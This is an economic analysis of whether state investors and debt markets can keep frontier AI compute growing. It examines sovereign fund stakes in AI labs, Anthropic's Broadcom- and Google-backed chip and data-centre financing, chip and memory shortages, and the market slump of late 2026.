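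By the same rule, a single backer would have to set aside $450 billion to cover the $45 billion a year that OpenAI is using up. That is almost half of the $925 billion that Patterson gives as the size of Saudi Arabia's PIF, and it assumes OpenAI's needs stop growing. No sovereign fund is likely to do this for one company, so a fund that wants to protect a lab from a bad market has to commit itself in advance.

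Investors who buy shares in one funding round don't have to buy in the next. The closest thing to a standing commitment is a habit of reinvesting. GIC (2026) describes its repeated purchases of Anthropic shares as its "lifecycle investment approach", and it took part in three successive rounds in under nine months. But Anthropic's valuation rose from $183 billion to $965 billion over those rounds, and many private investors were buying too. Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026) mentions worries about "runaway spending and shaky markets" in February, but the round still went ahead. GIC has not had to decide whether to invest in Anthropic when others would not.

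Commitment also has a drawback, shown in the last row of the table. Investors who can't get their money back when a project fails lose the option to stop, so in good times the project is worth slightly less to them than if they had funded it one round at a time. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf contrast a coal plant with a new kind of biofuel refinery. Coal technology is proven, so investors can commit the full sum at the start, but the refinery needs pilot plants, and investors want to see how those perform first. A data centre with a tenant on a long lease is more like the coal plant, while a lab trying out new training methods is more like the refinery. Investors therefore give up less by making long commitments to data centres, though the lab probably needs such commitments more.

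The model describes firms that can't survive without outside money. A committed backer would therefore be worth more to OpenAI, with its large losses, than to Anthropic, which nearly covers its costs.

### When a lab expects to be rescued

The Hungarian economist János Kornai noticed that state-owned firms in socialist economies kept making losses because their managers expected the state to cover them. He called this a soft budget constraint. Economists now apply the idea to market economies too, and *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) compares it with other cases in which people struggle to commit in advance.

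Suppose a lab spends $10 billion on a model that turns out to be worthless as it stands, but another $10 billion would make it worth $12 billion. Nobody would knowingly start a project that costs $20 billion and returns $12 billion. But once the first $10 billion is spent, a backer gains $2 billion by paying for the rest. A rich backer will therefore pay, even after threatening not to, and a lab that knows this has less reason to turn down doubtful projects. A backer with only $10 billion can't pay for the rest, so the lab has to choose more carefully.

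A soft budget constraint could raise the financial limit before any rescue took place. Suppliers sign long contracts, such as those behind Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments, only if they expect the lab to pay. If they believed a rich state would rescue a lab, they would probably sign larger contracts with it, and banks would lend more against those contracts. Compute spending would grow, though some of it would go to projects that a lab without a rescuer would have dropped.

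A contract that guarantees money to sound projects in a downturn may also guarantee it to projects that have failed on their merits, because an outside investor often can't prove such a failure to a court. In Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's example, this problem lowers the value of a promise to fund two rounds by $18 million.

A state that can afford to rescue a lab still needs a reason to do so. According to Aroko, no frontier lab has given a sovereign investor a board seat or special control rights. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, owns shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. If one of them got into trouble, some of its customers would move to the other two, so MGX has less to lose from letting it fail than a government that backs a single national champion.

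A state has more reason to rescue data centres on its own soil. In Abu Dhabi, the technology company G42 is working with OpenAI and others on Stargate UAE, a cluster of AI chips that will draw one gigawatt of power on a planned five-gigawatt campus. Hancock reports that the United Arab Emirates wants AI to contribute 40% of its GDP by 2031. A government with that target would not want to leave the campus half built, and OpenAI, as a partner, may benefit even if nobody has promised it support.

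### How state equity lets a project borrow more

Lenders limit how much they lend against a data centre because its value could fall. If a $10 billion data centre might fetch only $6 billion after its tenant went bankrupt, cautious lenders will supply at most $6 billion. Shareholders have to put up the other $4 billion, and they take the first losses if the data centre loses value.

If private shareholders will risk only $2 billion on a planned $10 billion data centre, the developer can borrow $3 billion and build one half the size. If a state fund adds $2 billion, lenders will add another $3 billion and the developer can build the full project. Each dollar from the state brings in $1.50 of additional borrowing.

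The AI Infrastructure Partnership relies on this effect. BlackRock founded it in 2024 with MGX, Microsoft and Global Infrastructure Partners. They aimed to raise $30 billion of equity and invest up to $100 billion including debt, or up to $2.33 of borrowing for every dollar of equity. Kuwait's sovereign fund joined later.

In July 2026 a group that included MGX and the partnership completed its purchase of Aligned Data Centers, an American company (Rahman, 2026, *BlackRock-MGX consortium commits $5bn for Aligned Data Centres after closing acquisition*). The deal valued Aligned at $40 billion including its debt, but most of that bought an existing business from the Australian firm Macquarie and its co-investors rather than new capacity. The sellers may invest the proceeds in more data centres or in something else. The further $5 billion that the buyers committed to Aligned is more likely to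 add computing power.

State money can also support borrowing indirectly. A lab that has sold shares to sovereign funds has more cash, which makes it a safer tenant and lets its landlord borrow more against the lease. Some of the cash that Anthropic held when it filed to go public came from state investors.

Extra equity brings in extra debt only while lenders will lend more. If banks and bond buyers decide they already hold too much AI debt, a state fund has to replace their money dollar for dollar. The same $2 billion then pays for $2 billion of data centre instead of $5 billion.

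### State investors in the frontier labs

State-linked investors have taken part in large funding rounds at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Hancock and *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (Ya Libnan, 2026) both cover xAI's funding, and the latter also describes OpenAI's 2026 round. *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* (The National, 2026) mentions MGX's investment in OpenAI a year earlier. Anthropic (2026) and the company's other announcements list the main investors in its rounds. Temasek and GIC belong to the government of Singapore, QIA is Qatar's sovereign fund, and Humain is an AI company backed by PIF.

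| Date | Lab | Size of round | State-linked investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | xAI | $6bn | QIA, Oman Investment Authority |
| 2025 | OpenAI | $40bn | MGX |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | $13bn | GIC, QIA |
| January 2026 | xAI | $20bn | MGX, Humain ($3bn) |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $30bn | GIC (joint leader), MGX (co-leader), QIA, Temasek |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122bn | MGX (co-leader) |
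| May 2026 | Anthropic | $65bn | GIC (co-leader), MGX, Temasek |

These rounds raised $296 billion in total, but the labs rarely disclose how much each investor paid. Humain's $3 billion, 15% of xAI's 2026 round, is one of the few known amounts. Knowing who led a round is little help in estimating their share of it, especially when there are several leaders. Anthropic's May round had four leaders, six co-leaders and many other large investors, and $15 billion of the $65 billion came from hyperscalers that had promised it earlier.

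MGX plans to invest up to $10 billion a year, according to 卜's *阿布扎比MGX募资500亿美元，加码AI基础设施投资*, a Chinese article relaying Bloomberg's reporting. The four rounds that MGX joined in 2026 raised $237 billion, so if it had put that full annual budget into them, it would have supplied about 4% of the money. It may have exceeded its budget, but it would have had to invest several times as much to become a main source of the labs' funds.

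MGX is also a partner in Stargate, a venture with OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to build $500 billion of data centres. Ithildin's *MGX Fund Management Limited*, citing the news site The Information, puts MGX's initial commitment at about $7 billion, the same as Oracle's. That is about 1.4% of the $500 billion, though the $7 billion figure is second-hand and MGX may have committed more since.

MGX, which newspapers often call a sovereign wealth fund, also manages other people's money. Its partners are G42 and the sovereign fund Mubadala, and its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the Emirates' national security adviser. In mid-2026 it closed a $49 billion fund, above its target of $45 billion, with investors from the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe. *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026) notes that Abu Dhabi was relying on outside investors for the first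 time. These investors include pension funds, which need returns to pay their members. The more MGX depends on such investors, the harder it will be for it to accept low returns for Abu Dhabi's sake.

Most of these rounds would probably have gone ahead without state money. AI companies had raised $416.6 billion in 2026 by the start of July, nearly double the total for all of 2025, and private investors bought into every round alongside the states. When a round has plenty of willing buyers, one more buyer mainly pushes up the share price. The higher price still helps the lab a little, because the lab sells less of the company to raise the same cash.

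One useful test, proposed by Aroko, is whether a frontier lab ever has a funding round that it can't complete without a large state investor. OpenAI's struggle to finish a $20 billion round at the end of 2026 may provide that test. If private investors hold back and a sovereign fund supplies the rest of the money on terms they refused, that would be much better evidence than any round in the table that state money can keep compute spending growing when private investors are unwilling to invest more.

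## The case that finance is not what limits compute growth now

State money can keep compute growing only if a shortage of money would otherwise stop it. When money is short, builders who have sites and chip orders can't find lenders, or lenders charge them much more. That should look different from a chip shortage, in which factories sell out and customers who have the money must wait. In October 2026 there were signs of both shortages.

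### How other companies borrowed $50 billion for Anthropic

*Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, a case study Epoch AI published in August 2026, gives the most detailed argument that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute growth. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI found that other companies raised $49.7 billion of debt for the programme, $34.5 billion of it for chips and $15.2 billion for data centres.

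The chips are TPUs, AI chips that Google develops with Broadcom's help. AI XPV Platform borrows the money, buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. It is a special purpose vehicle, a separate company that exists only to carry out a particular deal. It uses the lease payments to pay interest and repay the debt, and the racks serve as collateral in case the payments stop. In *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, capefearadvisors points out that the debt is on the vehicle's books, not Anthropic's, because the vehicle owns the racks.

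Funds managed by Apollo, an American asset manager, led the lending, together with its competitor Blackstone and several banks. The lenders pay out the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, so they never lend much before the equipment that secures the debt is in place. They are due to pay out around $24 billion by summer 2027.

The debt has three layers, or tranches, which differ in who gets repaid first and whether Broadcom protects the lender.

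| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Repaid | Protected by Broadcom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6bn | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | before B | yes |
| A2 | $24bn | 5.75% | before B | yes |
| B | $4.5bn | 8.5% | after A1 and A2 | no |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. If the vehicle still owed $20 billion to the A1 and A2 lenders and $3 billion to the B lenders, and the racks sold for $12 billion, the A1 and A2 lenders would get all of it. Broadcom would pay them the remaining $8 billion, and the B lenders would get nothing. According to its filings, Broadcom could owe at most $29 billion.

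An Apollo unit also put $800 million of equity into the vehicle and effectively owns it, according to Bloomberg reporting carried in Communications Today's *Apollo wraps up $35B debt to buy AI chips for Anthropic*. That equity was only about 2% of the money. Because Broadcom's promise protected most of the lenders, the deal needed hardly any equity from anyone, including sovereign funds.

### What lenders charged without Broadcom's protection

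Buyers of the $4.5 billion B tranche depend on Anthropic's payments and on what the racks could be sold for. They asked for 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders. Some of that pays them for being repaid after A1 and A2, so Epoch AI treats 2.75 points as the most that Broadcom's protection could have been worth to lenders.

That is a small premium if default was a serious worry. A B lender who expected to lose everything in a default would break even, compared with holding A2, at a default risk of about 2.5% a year, or 12% over five years. One who expected to recover half would break even at about 5% a year. (Bloomberg reported that B sold at face value. 李, in *博通联手阿波罗、黑石打造350亿美元AI融资平台，Anthropic成首个大客户*, cites the Financial Times for a price of 98 to 99 cents on the dollar, which would make the return slightly higher than 8.5%.)

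The protection also saves relatively little money. Repaying $24 billion in five equal yearly instalments costs $5.7 billion a year at 5.75% and $6.1 billion at 8.5%. Most of each instalment pays for the chips rather than interest, so Anthropic could probably have afforded the higher rate on the whole sum.

It is much less clear that lenders would have supplied the whole sum. B is only 13% of the debt, and nobody tried to sell $34.5 billion without Broadcom. Investors might have bought another $5 billion at 8.5%, or another $30 billion. Epoch AI is right that some investors will lend directly against Anthropic's prospects, but how much they would lend is still a guess.

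Profit was reason enough for all of these lenders. Banks bought A1, and the buyers of A2 included Athene, Apollo's insurance business, which needs dependable income to pay its policyholders. These lenders want to be repaid within about five years, with interest at ordinary rates. If enough such lenders will lend on these terms, a lab can expand without investors who accept low returns or wait decades.

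### Five data centres with Google behind the rent

Anthropic also needs data centres to house the racks. Fluidstack, which runs data centres for AI companies, is renting five sites and will lease the capacity to Anthropic. At each site, a developer contributes the land, a power connection and permits. A project company borrows the money for construction, owns the finished building and repays its lenders from Fluidstack's rent.

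| Site | Developer or sponsor | Capacity for computing equipment | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.20bn |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.73bn |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.30bn |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25bn |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.70bn |
| Together | | 1,428 MW | $15.18bn |

Google protects these lenders in roughly the way Broadcom protects the lenders to the chip vehicle, though the details vary by site. At Lake Mariner, if Fluidstack stops paying, Google can cover the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares.

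Google's support there starts only when TeraWulf delivers a building and the lease begins. Until then, the lenders depend on TeraWulf to finish construction. They charge 7.75%, two percentage points more than the A2 lenders charge for chips, and Epoch AI thinks the risk of delays and the conditions on Google's support explain part of the rate. Fluidstack's first lease lasts ten years, with two five-year extension options. Private lenders have therefore financed buildings as well as chips, even though buildings better suit owners who can wait longer for returns.

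### A harder sale in October

Epoch AI calls Anthropic a good test because much of the financing came together in early 2026, before the company's revenue took off. That may be true of the data-centre loans, but the chip deal, about 70% of the debt, closed in June. By then Anthropic had just raised $65 billion from shareholders, and its annualised revenue had passed $47 billion, more than five times what it was when the company announced the programme. Investors were also eager to lend at the time.

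Broadcom soon sought more debt. *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips* (Dina, 2026) described talks in August, when Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $65 billion. The deal came on 26 October, the day Anthropic filed to go public, while AI shares were falling. *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, a Reuters report published by KSL, puts the deal at $63 billion, including about $43.5 billion of senior debt supported by Broadcom. A new vehicle will again buy the chips and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries starting in 2027.

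The deal nearly failed. *630亿美元，史上最大规模AI基建融资* (董, 2026), drawing on the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg, reports that some banks considered leaving because they thought the pay was too low for the risk. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, spent the last weekend negotiating with bank executives and agreed to higher interest rates and stronger protection against losses. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom has to pay the difference between 72.5% of the outstanding lease amount and what the racks sell for. For example, if $40 billion were outstanding and the racks sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion.

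Higher rates alone wouldn't have made the chips unaffordable, since an extra percentage point adds less than 3% to the instalments on a five-year loan. A bank with no room for more AI debt is a bigger problem. 董 reports that many banks were still trying to sell loans they had committed to earlier in the year, some at a discount. They plan to sell about $21 billion of the October debt as bonds, perhaps as early as the first quarter of 2027. If those bonds sell badly, the banks will have less room for the next deal.

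Lenders took on more of Anthropic's own risk in October than in June. About $18 billion of the October debt has no protection from Broadcom, four times as much as before, and Blackstone agreed to supply half of that $18 billion. So the market for unprotected debt was growing even as lenders became harder to persuade.

The plans require financing to grow much more. Apollo (2026) announced the June deal as the first on a platform intended to support more than 20 gigawatts of computing by the end of 2028, for Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. At the June deal's price, the chips for 20 gigawatts would cost about $700 billion. The June and October deals together supply $97.5 billion, about a seventh of that. All AI-related financing worldwide came to just over $455 billion in 2026 up to late October.

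Broadcom can't guarantee that much without endangering its own credit. Campbell and Pau called even the June backstop a risky way to boost chip demand, and the rating agency Moody's warned in October that the risk would rise if Broadcom made several such deals in a short time. Ordinary lenders financed Anthropic largely because of two suppliers' promises. If those suppliers reach their limit, someone else, such as a sovereign fund, will have to bear the risk.

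### Builders without a guarantor

Smaller cloud companies have more trouble raising money. *Capital, Not Compute, is the Real AI Bottleneck*, an article from the partnerships team at The Information, draws on a panel with executives from three of them. The title is the article's own claim, which the executives' remarks only partly support. Charles Fisher, finance chief of Lambda, said lenders worry about how long chips last and how few customers there are. He also said financing can be "less of a capital problem and more of a choreography problem", because data centres take years to build while demand arrives quickly. Nick Robbins of CoreWeave said capital markets "will always have money" for projects with investment-grade customer contracts.

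Robbins's condition excludes many builders. In October, Morgan Stanley was struggling to sell about $300 million of bonds for a Kansas City data centre that Lambda operates, even after roughly doubling the yield, according to 董. Lambda had no company like Broadcom or Google to reassure lenders. The size of the deal can't have been the obstacle, because it was tiny compared with Anthropic's $63 billion.

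When chips are scarce, though, a builder that can't raise money doesn't necessarily reduce the world's computing power. If Lambda can't pay for an order, another company can buy the chips, and total compute still grows as fast as factories can supply chips. Tight credit would limit the total only once chips went unsold or finished data centres stood empty.

### Chips and memory are still sold out

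TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the main processors for nearly all the leading AI chips, told analysts on 15 October that it saw no sign of weakening demand (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*). Its demand estimate accounts for cloud companies' finances, data-centre construction and electricity supply, and still exceeds what the company can make. TSMC expects supply to be even tighter in 2027.

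TSMC has an obvious interest in reassuring investors, but it is spending $60–64 billion this year on factories and equipment and would be left with idle factories if it overestimated demand. Its chairman, C.C. Wei, was also more cautious than the company's 2027 forecast suggests. He said the gap was still large but that he couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

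The scarcest component of AI chips has changed. An AI chip combines processors cut from advanced silicon wafers (logic), high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processors, and packaging that joins the two. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks how much of each component is used by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, the four leading American designers. In late 2024 and early 2025 they used almost all of TSMC's advanced packaging. TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity, and memory became the scarcest component. By the second half of 2025 the four designers were using nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027.

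Their spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about two thirds of the increase. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, which supply the memory, were effectively sold out. Under those conditions, a new investor who gives a lab money to buy chips mostly helps it outbid other labs.

Advanced logic has been easier to get because phones and computers use most of it. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers took about 12% of production in 2025, by value, so they could outbid phone makers for more. They can't do this for long, because if their share doubled every year and total output stayed the same, it would reach 96% by 2028.

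TSMC has nearly 25 expansion projects under way, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026). They include a newly announced factory in Tainan that will start volume production in the first half of 2028. A sovereign fund couldn't bring that production forward to 2027 by offering money today.

TSMC doesn't need the fund's cash either. It earned about $24 billion in the third quarter and spent $13.8 billion on factories and equipment. More capacity would depend on TSMC's willingness to risk a glut. Outside money might help if the investor agreed to pay for a factory even when nobody needed its output. Some customers have reportedly offered to finance SK Hynix's new production lines and the lithography machines that go in them. A state willing to wait for returns could make the same offer and ease the shortage a few years later, which would increase total compute more than buying chips that already have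 a buyer.

### Each tenfold increase takes longer to build

Epoch AI estimates how far ahead a lab has to plan at each scale, from renting a few chips to building a factory. The forecast is based on figures from mid-2025.

| Value of the compute a lab wants | What has to happen first | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30m | rent chips | almost none |
| $30m–1bn | buy chips | about 6 months |
| $3bn | build a data centre | 1–2 years |
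| $10–30bn | build a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30bn | expand a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300bn | build a new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

The lead time grows by four or five years between $30 million and $300 billion, or about one year for each of the four tenfold increases. Epoch AI valued OpenAI's compute at over $15 billion in 2025 and put its growth at 2.2-fold a year, which would make it worth a trillion dollars around 2030. Epoch AI estimated that longer lead times would push that back to around 2035.

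If each tenfold step added a year, that alone would delay the trillion-dollar mark by about two years. Epoch AI gets a five-year delay because it assumes that delays accumulate. When investors fund one round at a time, a late round makes every later round late. Part of the delay is therefore financial. An investor who paid for the next round without waiting for results could remove that part, but construction would still take years.

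So far the labs have grown faster than this forecast. By OpenAI's own figures, its computing capacity roughly tripled, from 0.6 gigawatts in 2024 to 1.9 in 2025, and it planned to spend about three times as much on compute in 2026 as the year before. A lab that rents can expand faster than anyone can build, if cloud companies started building early enough. Building can also take less than the typical one to two years. xAI finished its first Memphis data centre in 122 days. Epoch AI itself says the effect could be half as large as its main estimate, and it thinks shifting chips to training could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another year or two.

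In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether training runs could keep growing until 2030 and expected power to be the tightest limit, followed by chip manufacturing. In 2025, memory and packaging ran short instead, and TSMC still thinks chips are a tighter limit than its customers' power supply. But supplying enough power still looks difficult. The 2024 study's central projection left about 30 gigawatts for all AI data centres in the United States by 2030. Apollo's announced platform is meant to support more than 20 gigawatts worldwide by 2028, for the customers of a single chip supplier. Either American power capacity will grow much faster than the study assumed, or much of that computing will have to go elsewhere or arrive late.

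Money can relieve a power shortage, given time. The 2024 study estimated that the infrastructure to power a large training run would cost about 40% as much as the chips, and that a builder willing to pay for new power stations would need to plan three to five years ahead. Private lenders usually wait for a lab to sign a contract before funding power stations, but a sovereign fund could pay for them earlier.

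### China has patient money and too few chips

China offers some evidence of what happens when a state has plenty of money but can't get enough advanced chips. The Communist Party's Politburo called for more "patient capital" in April 2024. In January 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, told officials not to judge government funds only by the profit or loss on a single project or in a single year. The state can accept such losses and still want a profit overall.

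The funds are large and long-lived. The third phase of the national chip fund, founded in 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) and a fifteen-year term. A national venture fund announced in 2025 has a twenty-year term and is meant to attract about 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion), including money from local governments and private investors.

Chinese companies were major buyers of high-bandwidth memory in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung alone shipped them 7 million stacks that December, worth about $1.4 billion. That is enough for nearly 900,000 AI chips with eight stacks each, the number in Nvidia's B300. New American export controls then effectively closed the Chinese market to the three suppliers. The December shipment cost about 3% of the chip fund's capital, so the purchases can't have stopped for lack of money.

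The comparison with American labs is imperfect because Chinese buyers face a legal ban. An American lab that can't get memory this year can pay more than its rivals, or help finance a production line and get memory later. A Chinese lab can't buy from the leading suppliers at any price, so the Chinese case makes money look less useful than it would be in an ordinary shortage.

Chinese funds can still pay for domestic factories that might eventually replace the missing imports. A fifteen-year term helps with this, since a new memory or logic factory may lose money for years before it makes good chips in quantity. But such a term does little for a Chinese lab that wants to train a larger model next year.

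## Did falling markets reduce AI spending in 2026?

Shares in AI companies fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, and some data-centre builders had to pay much more to borrow. The hyperscalers barely changed their spending plans, but they last updated them at the end of October, before some of the largest falls. In December it was still too early to tell whether investors had made them cut back.

A fall in a company's share price doesn't reduce its cash, but it matters if the company wants to sell new shares, pays its staff partly in shares or has managers who worry about what shareholders think. Higher borrowing costs affect a company's budget mainly when it takes on new debt, because most bonds pay a fixed rate. Neither slows compute growth until companies order fewer chips and data centres than they otherwise would have.

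### The October results

The Nasdaq Composite, a share index dominated by technology companies, reached a record on 6 October. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft reported their third-quarter results at the end of the month. The table combines figures from 张, Chittum and Fitzgerald.

| Company | Free cash flow, July–September | Share price after the results | Change in 2026 capex guidance since July |
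|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −$33.5bn | down about 7% | none |
| Alphabet | −$9.1bn | down 12.6% | none |
| Meta | −$2.1bn | down | bottom of range raised by $5bn |
| Microsoft | +$18.6bn | up about 4% | cut by $5bn |

Microsoft was the only one of the four to lower its guidance, and the only one with positive free cash flow and a rising share price. It attributed the cut to late deliveries of computing capacity from other companies. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that demand still exceeded supply. If unhappy shareholders had been forcing cuts, Amazon or Alphabet should have made one first. The four companies' combined guidance fell 0.3% at the midpoint, from $720–745 billion in July to $720–740 billion in October.

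Alphabet's shares had their worst day since it went public on 29 October, and the company lost about $500 billion in market value. AI spending was only part of the reason. Search revenue grew 12%, less than the 15% analysts had expected, and investors feared that AI answers were replacing ordinary searches. Its cash flow also looked worse than usual because it had paid a $5.2 billion European Union fine and bought parts for TPUs that it plans to sell.

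The four companies' combined free cash flow was $62 billion over the twelve months to September, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors, "We can fund this plan."

The next day, 30 October, was the Nasdaq's worst since June (Lang and Uberti, 2026, *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper*). Intel's shares fell 29% after it forecast a long slowdown in sales of personal computers. The AI boom was hurting computer makers by driving up the price of memory chips. Intel's fall was therefore partly a result of heavy AI spending, and is weak evidence about whether that spending was about to end.

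### Why investors sold in November

On 5 November the Nasdaq fell 5.5%, which left it about 12% below its October record, as The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Two days earlier, Democrats had won both houses of Congress, and voters had backed candidates and ballot measures that would limit data centres. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) attributes the fall mainly to the election, but also mentions higher interest rates and doubts about the return on AI spending.

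Analysts at UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30% of the data-centre capacity expected in the United States in 2028. Dan Ives, an analyst who is usually optimistic about technology shares, now expected growth in capital spending to peak in 2027 instead of 2028 or 2029. He still expected spending to easily exceed $1 trillion in 2027 (Oreskovic, 2026, *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*).

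These investors sold because they expected politicians to slow construction. If construction slows, the share prices will have fallen first, but that won't by itself show that the falling prices caused the slowdown. Better evidence that investors were restraining builders would be a company with permits, power and customers giving up a project because it couldn't raise the money on acceptable terms.

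Political limits could also move data centres instead of stopping them. Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said that building in the United States was "going to be harder" and that every hyperscaler was considering sites abroad.

Chip shares fell further than the market as a whole. The PHLX Semiconductor Index lost 15.4% in October and 11.7% in November, the first time since 2008 that it had fallen more than 10% two months in a row (Ehsan 2026, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*). It still ended November 33% higher than it started the year. Companies had made their 2026 spending plans when chip shares were much cheaper, so the price at the end of November gave them little reason to abandon those plans.

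Nvidia's shares fell 25% in November, but Broadcom's fell less than 1%. Investors who expected AI spending to collapse would have had good reason to sell both. Some of the trading also reflected news about Nvidia itself. *Chip Stocks Just Pulled a Whipsaw* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that chip shares rose sharply when Nvidia reinstated its chief executive, Jensen Huang, less than two weeks after he resigned, then lost most of the gain the next day.

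Chip stock prices were still volatile in December. The chip index fell 6.4% on December 4, a day after climbing back above 10,000 points, according to Ehsan's *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* (2026).

### Who has to pay more to borrow

Lenders charge a company the interest rate on government bonds plus a spread, an extra amount for the risk that the company won't repay. If lenders had lost confidence in AI, spreads should have risen for the companies building data centres.

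Brill (2026), in *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, finds that heavy AI borrowing had no effect on the broader market and puts the spread for American companies with good credit ratings at just under 0.8 percentage points at the end of November. Brill manages bond portfolios at the investment firm Invesco, which may hold these companies' debt. The figure covers all highly rated companies, so it could hide higher spreads for some hyperscalers, and Oracle's spread has widened.

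Brill calculates that hyperscalers' debt has grown by $365 billion since the end of 2024, while their yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation have grown by $323 billion. This comparison makes the debt look more manageable than it is, because those earnings leave out the cost of chips wearing out, which is one of the largest costs of running an AI data centre.

Neoclouds, the smaller companies that rent out AI chips, have had a much harder time. A five-year bond issued by CoreWeave, one of the largest, yielded 15% in October, up from 10% in July, according to a passage from The Economist in Econbrowser's *Insurance for AI Hyperscaler Debt, et al* (2026). The price of insuring CoreWeave's debt implied a more than 60% chance that the company would default within five years. The true chance is probably lower, because sellers also charge for taking the risk. The price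 reached a new record on 5 November.

A builder that needed a 15% annual return instead of 10% would have to bring in about 13% more cash each year from chips that last five years, and about 40% more from buildings that last 25. Customers might pay the increase for chips while they are scarce, but the increase for buildings would rule out many projects unless an investor willing to accept a lower return owned the building.

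Tight credit for neoclouds may already have affected a hyperscaler. Microsoft rents capacity from several of them, and it attributed its cut in guidance to late deliveries from outside suppliers. Reuters also mentions a Bloomberg report that Microsoft was watching some projects by Nebius, IREN and Nscale more closely. If the suppliers were late because they couldn't borrow, investors indirectly reduced Microsoft's spending a little. But the suppliers may equally have been waiting for power or equipment, and Microsoft has not said why they were late.

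Anthropic has a similar problem with Nscale, a British company that agreed to supply it with $45 billion of computing capacity. Anthropic may be able to cancel the deal if Nscale can't finance its data centre in West Virginia or misses the delivery deadline, according to Financial Times reporting relayed by 郑. Anthropic could look for the capacity elsewhere, but with chips sold out it might have to wait.

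Lenders have also tightened their terms. Brill describes investors asking for faster repayment, more collateral, stronger leases and buildings that are already finished. *Credit Desks Cool on AI Debt After the Ballot Shock* (2026), The Culled Criterion's AI-assisted summary of a Reuters report, describes banks tightening terms even on loans that hyperscalers had guaranteed. If a lender will fund only finished buildings, someone else has to finance the construction, which can stop a project even when the interest rate looks affordable.

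On 26 November the Bank of England warned that investors were financing AI in "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" ways, which made it more likely that trouble in one market would spread to others. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) also notes that government bond yields were near two-decade highs in several advanced economies, which raises borrowing costs even for companies whose spreads haven't changed. The main causes of the high yields were energy prices and government debt, but the Bank thinks AI investment may be adding to the pressure by increasing the demand for capital, which would make borrowing for the AI build-out itself more expensive.

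Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank of England's estimate that hyperscalers' AI-related bond sales would more than double to over $305 billion in 2026, about 8% of all bonds sold by highly rated companies. The Bank also estimated that hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments together exceeded $4 trillion, and it expected AI businesses to need still more outside finance in 2027. It warned about what could happen if investors lost confidence but did not forecast a fall in spending.

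The rating agency S&P also expected lenders to keep lending in 2027, though weaker borrowers could pay more and lose access to credit sooner, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Warns AI Buildout Could Raise Credit Risks in 2027* (2026). If that is right, neoclouds will shrink or be bought by stronger companies before hyperscalers have to stop building. Some executives expect only seven to ten of today's hundreds of neoclouds to survive.

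### Anthropic sold $81 billion of shares in a falling market

Anthropic went public on 19 November, two weeks after the Nasdaq's large fall. The offering was the biggest on record, with 980 million shares sold at $83 each, or about $81 billion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Investors had ordered about six times as many shares as were on offer, according to a headline in 每日经济新闻's *美股半导体板块盘中普遍下跌，费城半导体指数跌4.29%* (2026). Real demand was probably smaller, because investors often ask for more shares than they want when they expect an offering to be popular.

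The shares rose 17% on the first day. They fell below the offer price within a week but then recovered, and by 4 December they were about 45% above it, according to Forlini. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of compute spending, $81 billion would last about two years, but that spending has been growing fourfold a year.

The sale is strong evidence that Anthropic had not reached a financial limit in November, because public shareholders, who have no obvious reason to accept low returns, were willing to supply an enormous sum during a slump. It is much weaker evidence about other companies. OpenAI was struggling to finish a funding round a quarter the size, and two companies that build energy and data-centre projects, SB Energy and Firmus Grid, had postponed or shelved their listings by mid-October.

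Investors were becoming more selective, but that doesn't necessarily reduce total compute while chips are scarce, because Anthropic can rent the chips that a weaker lab can't afford.

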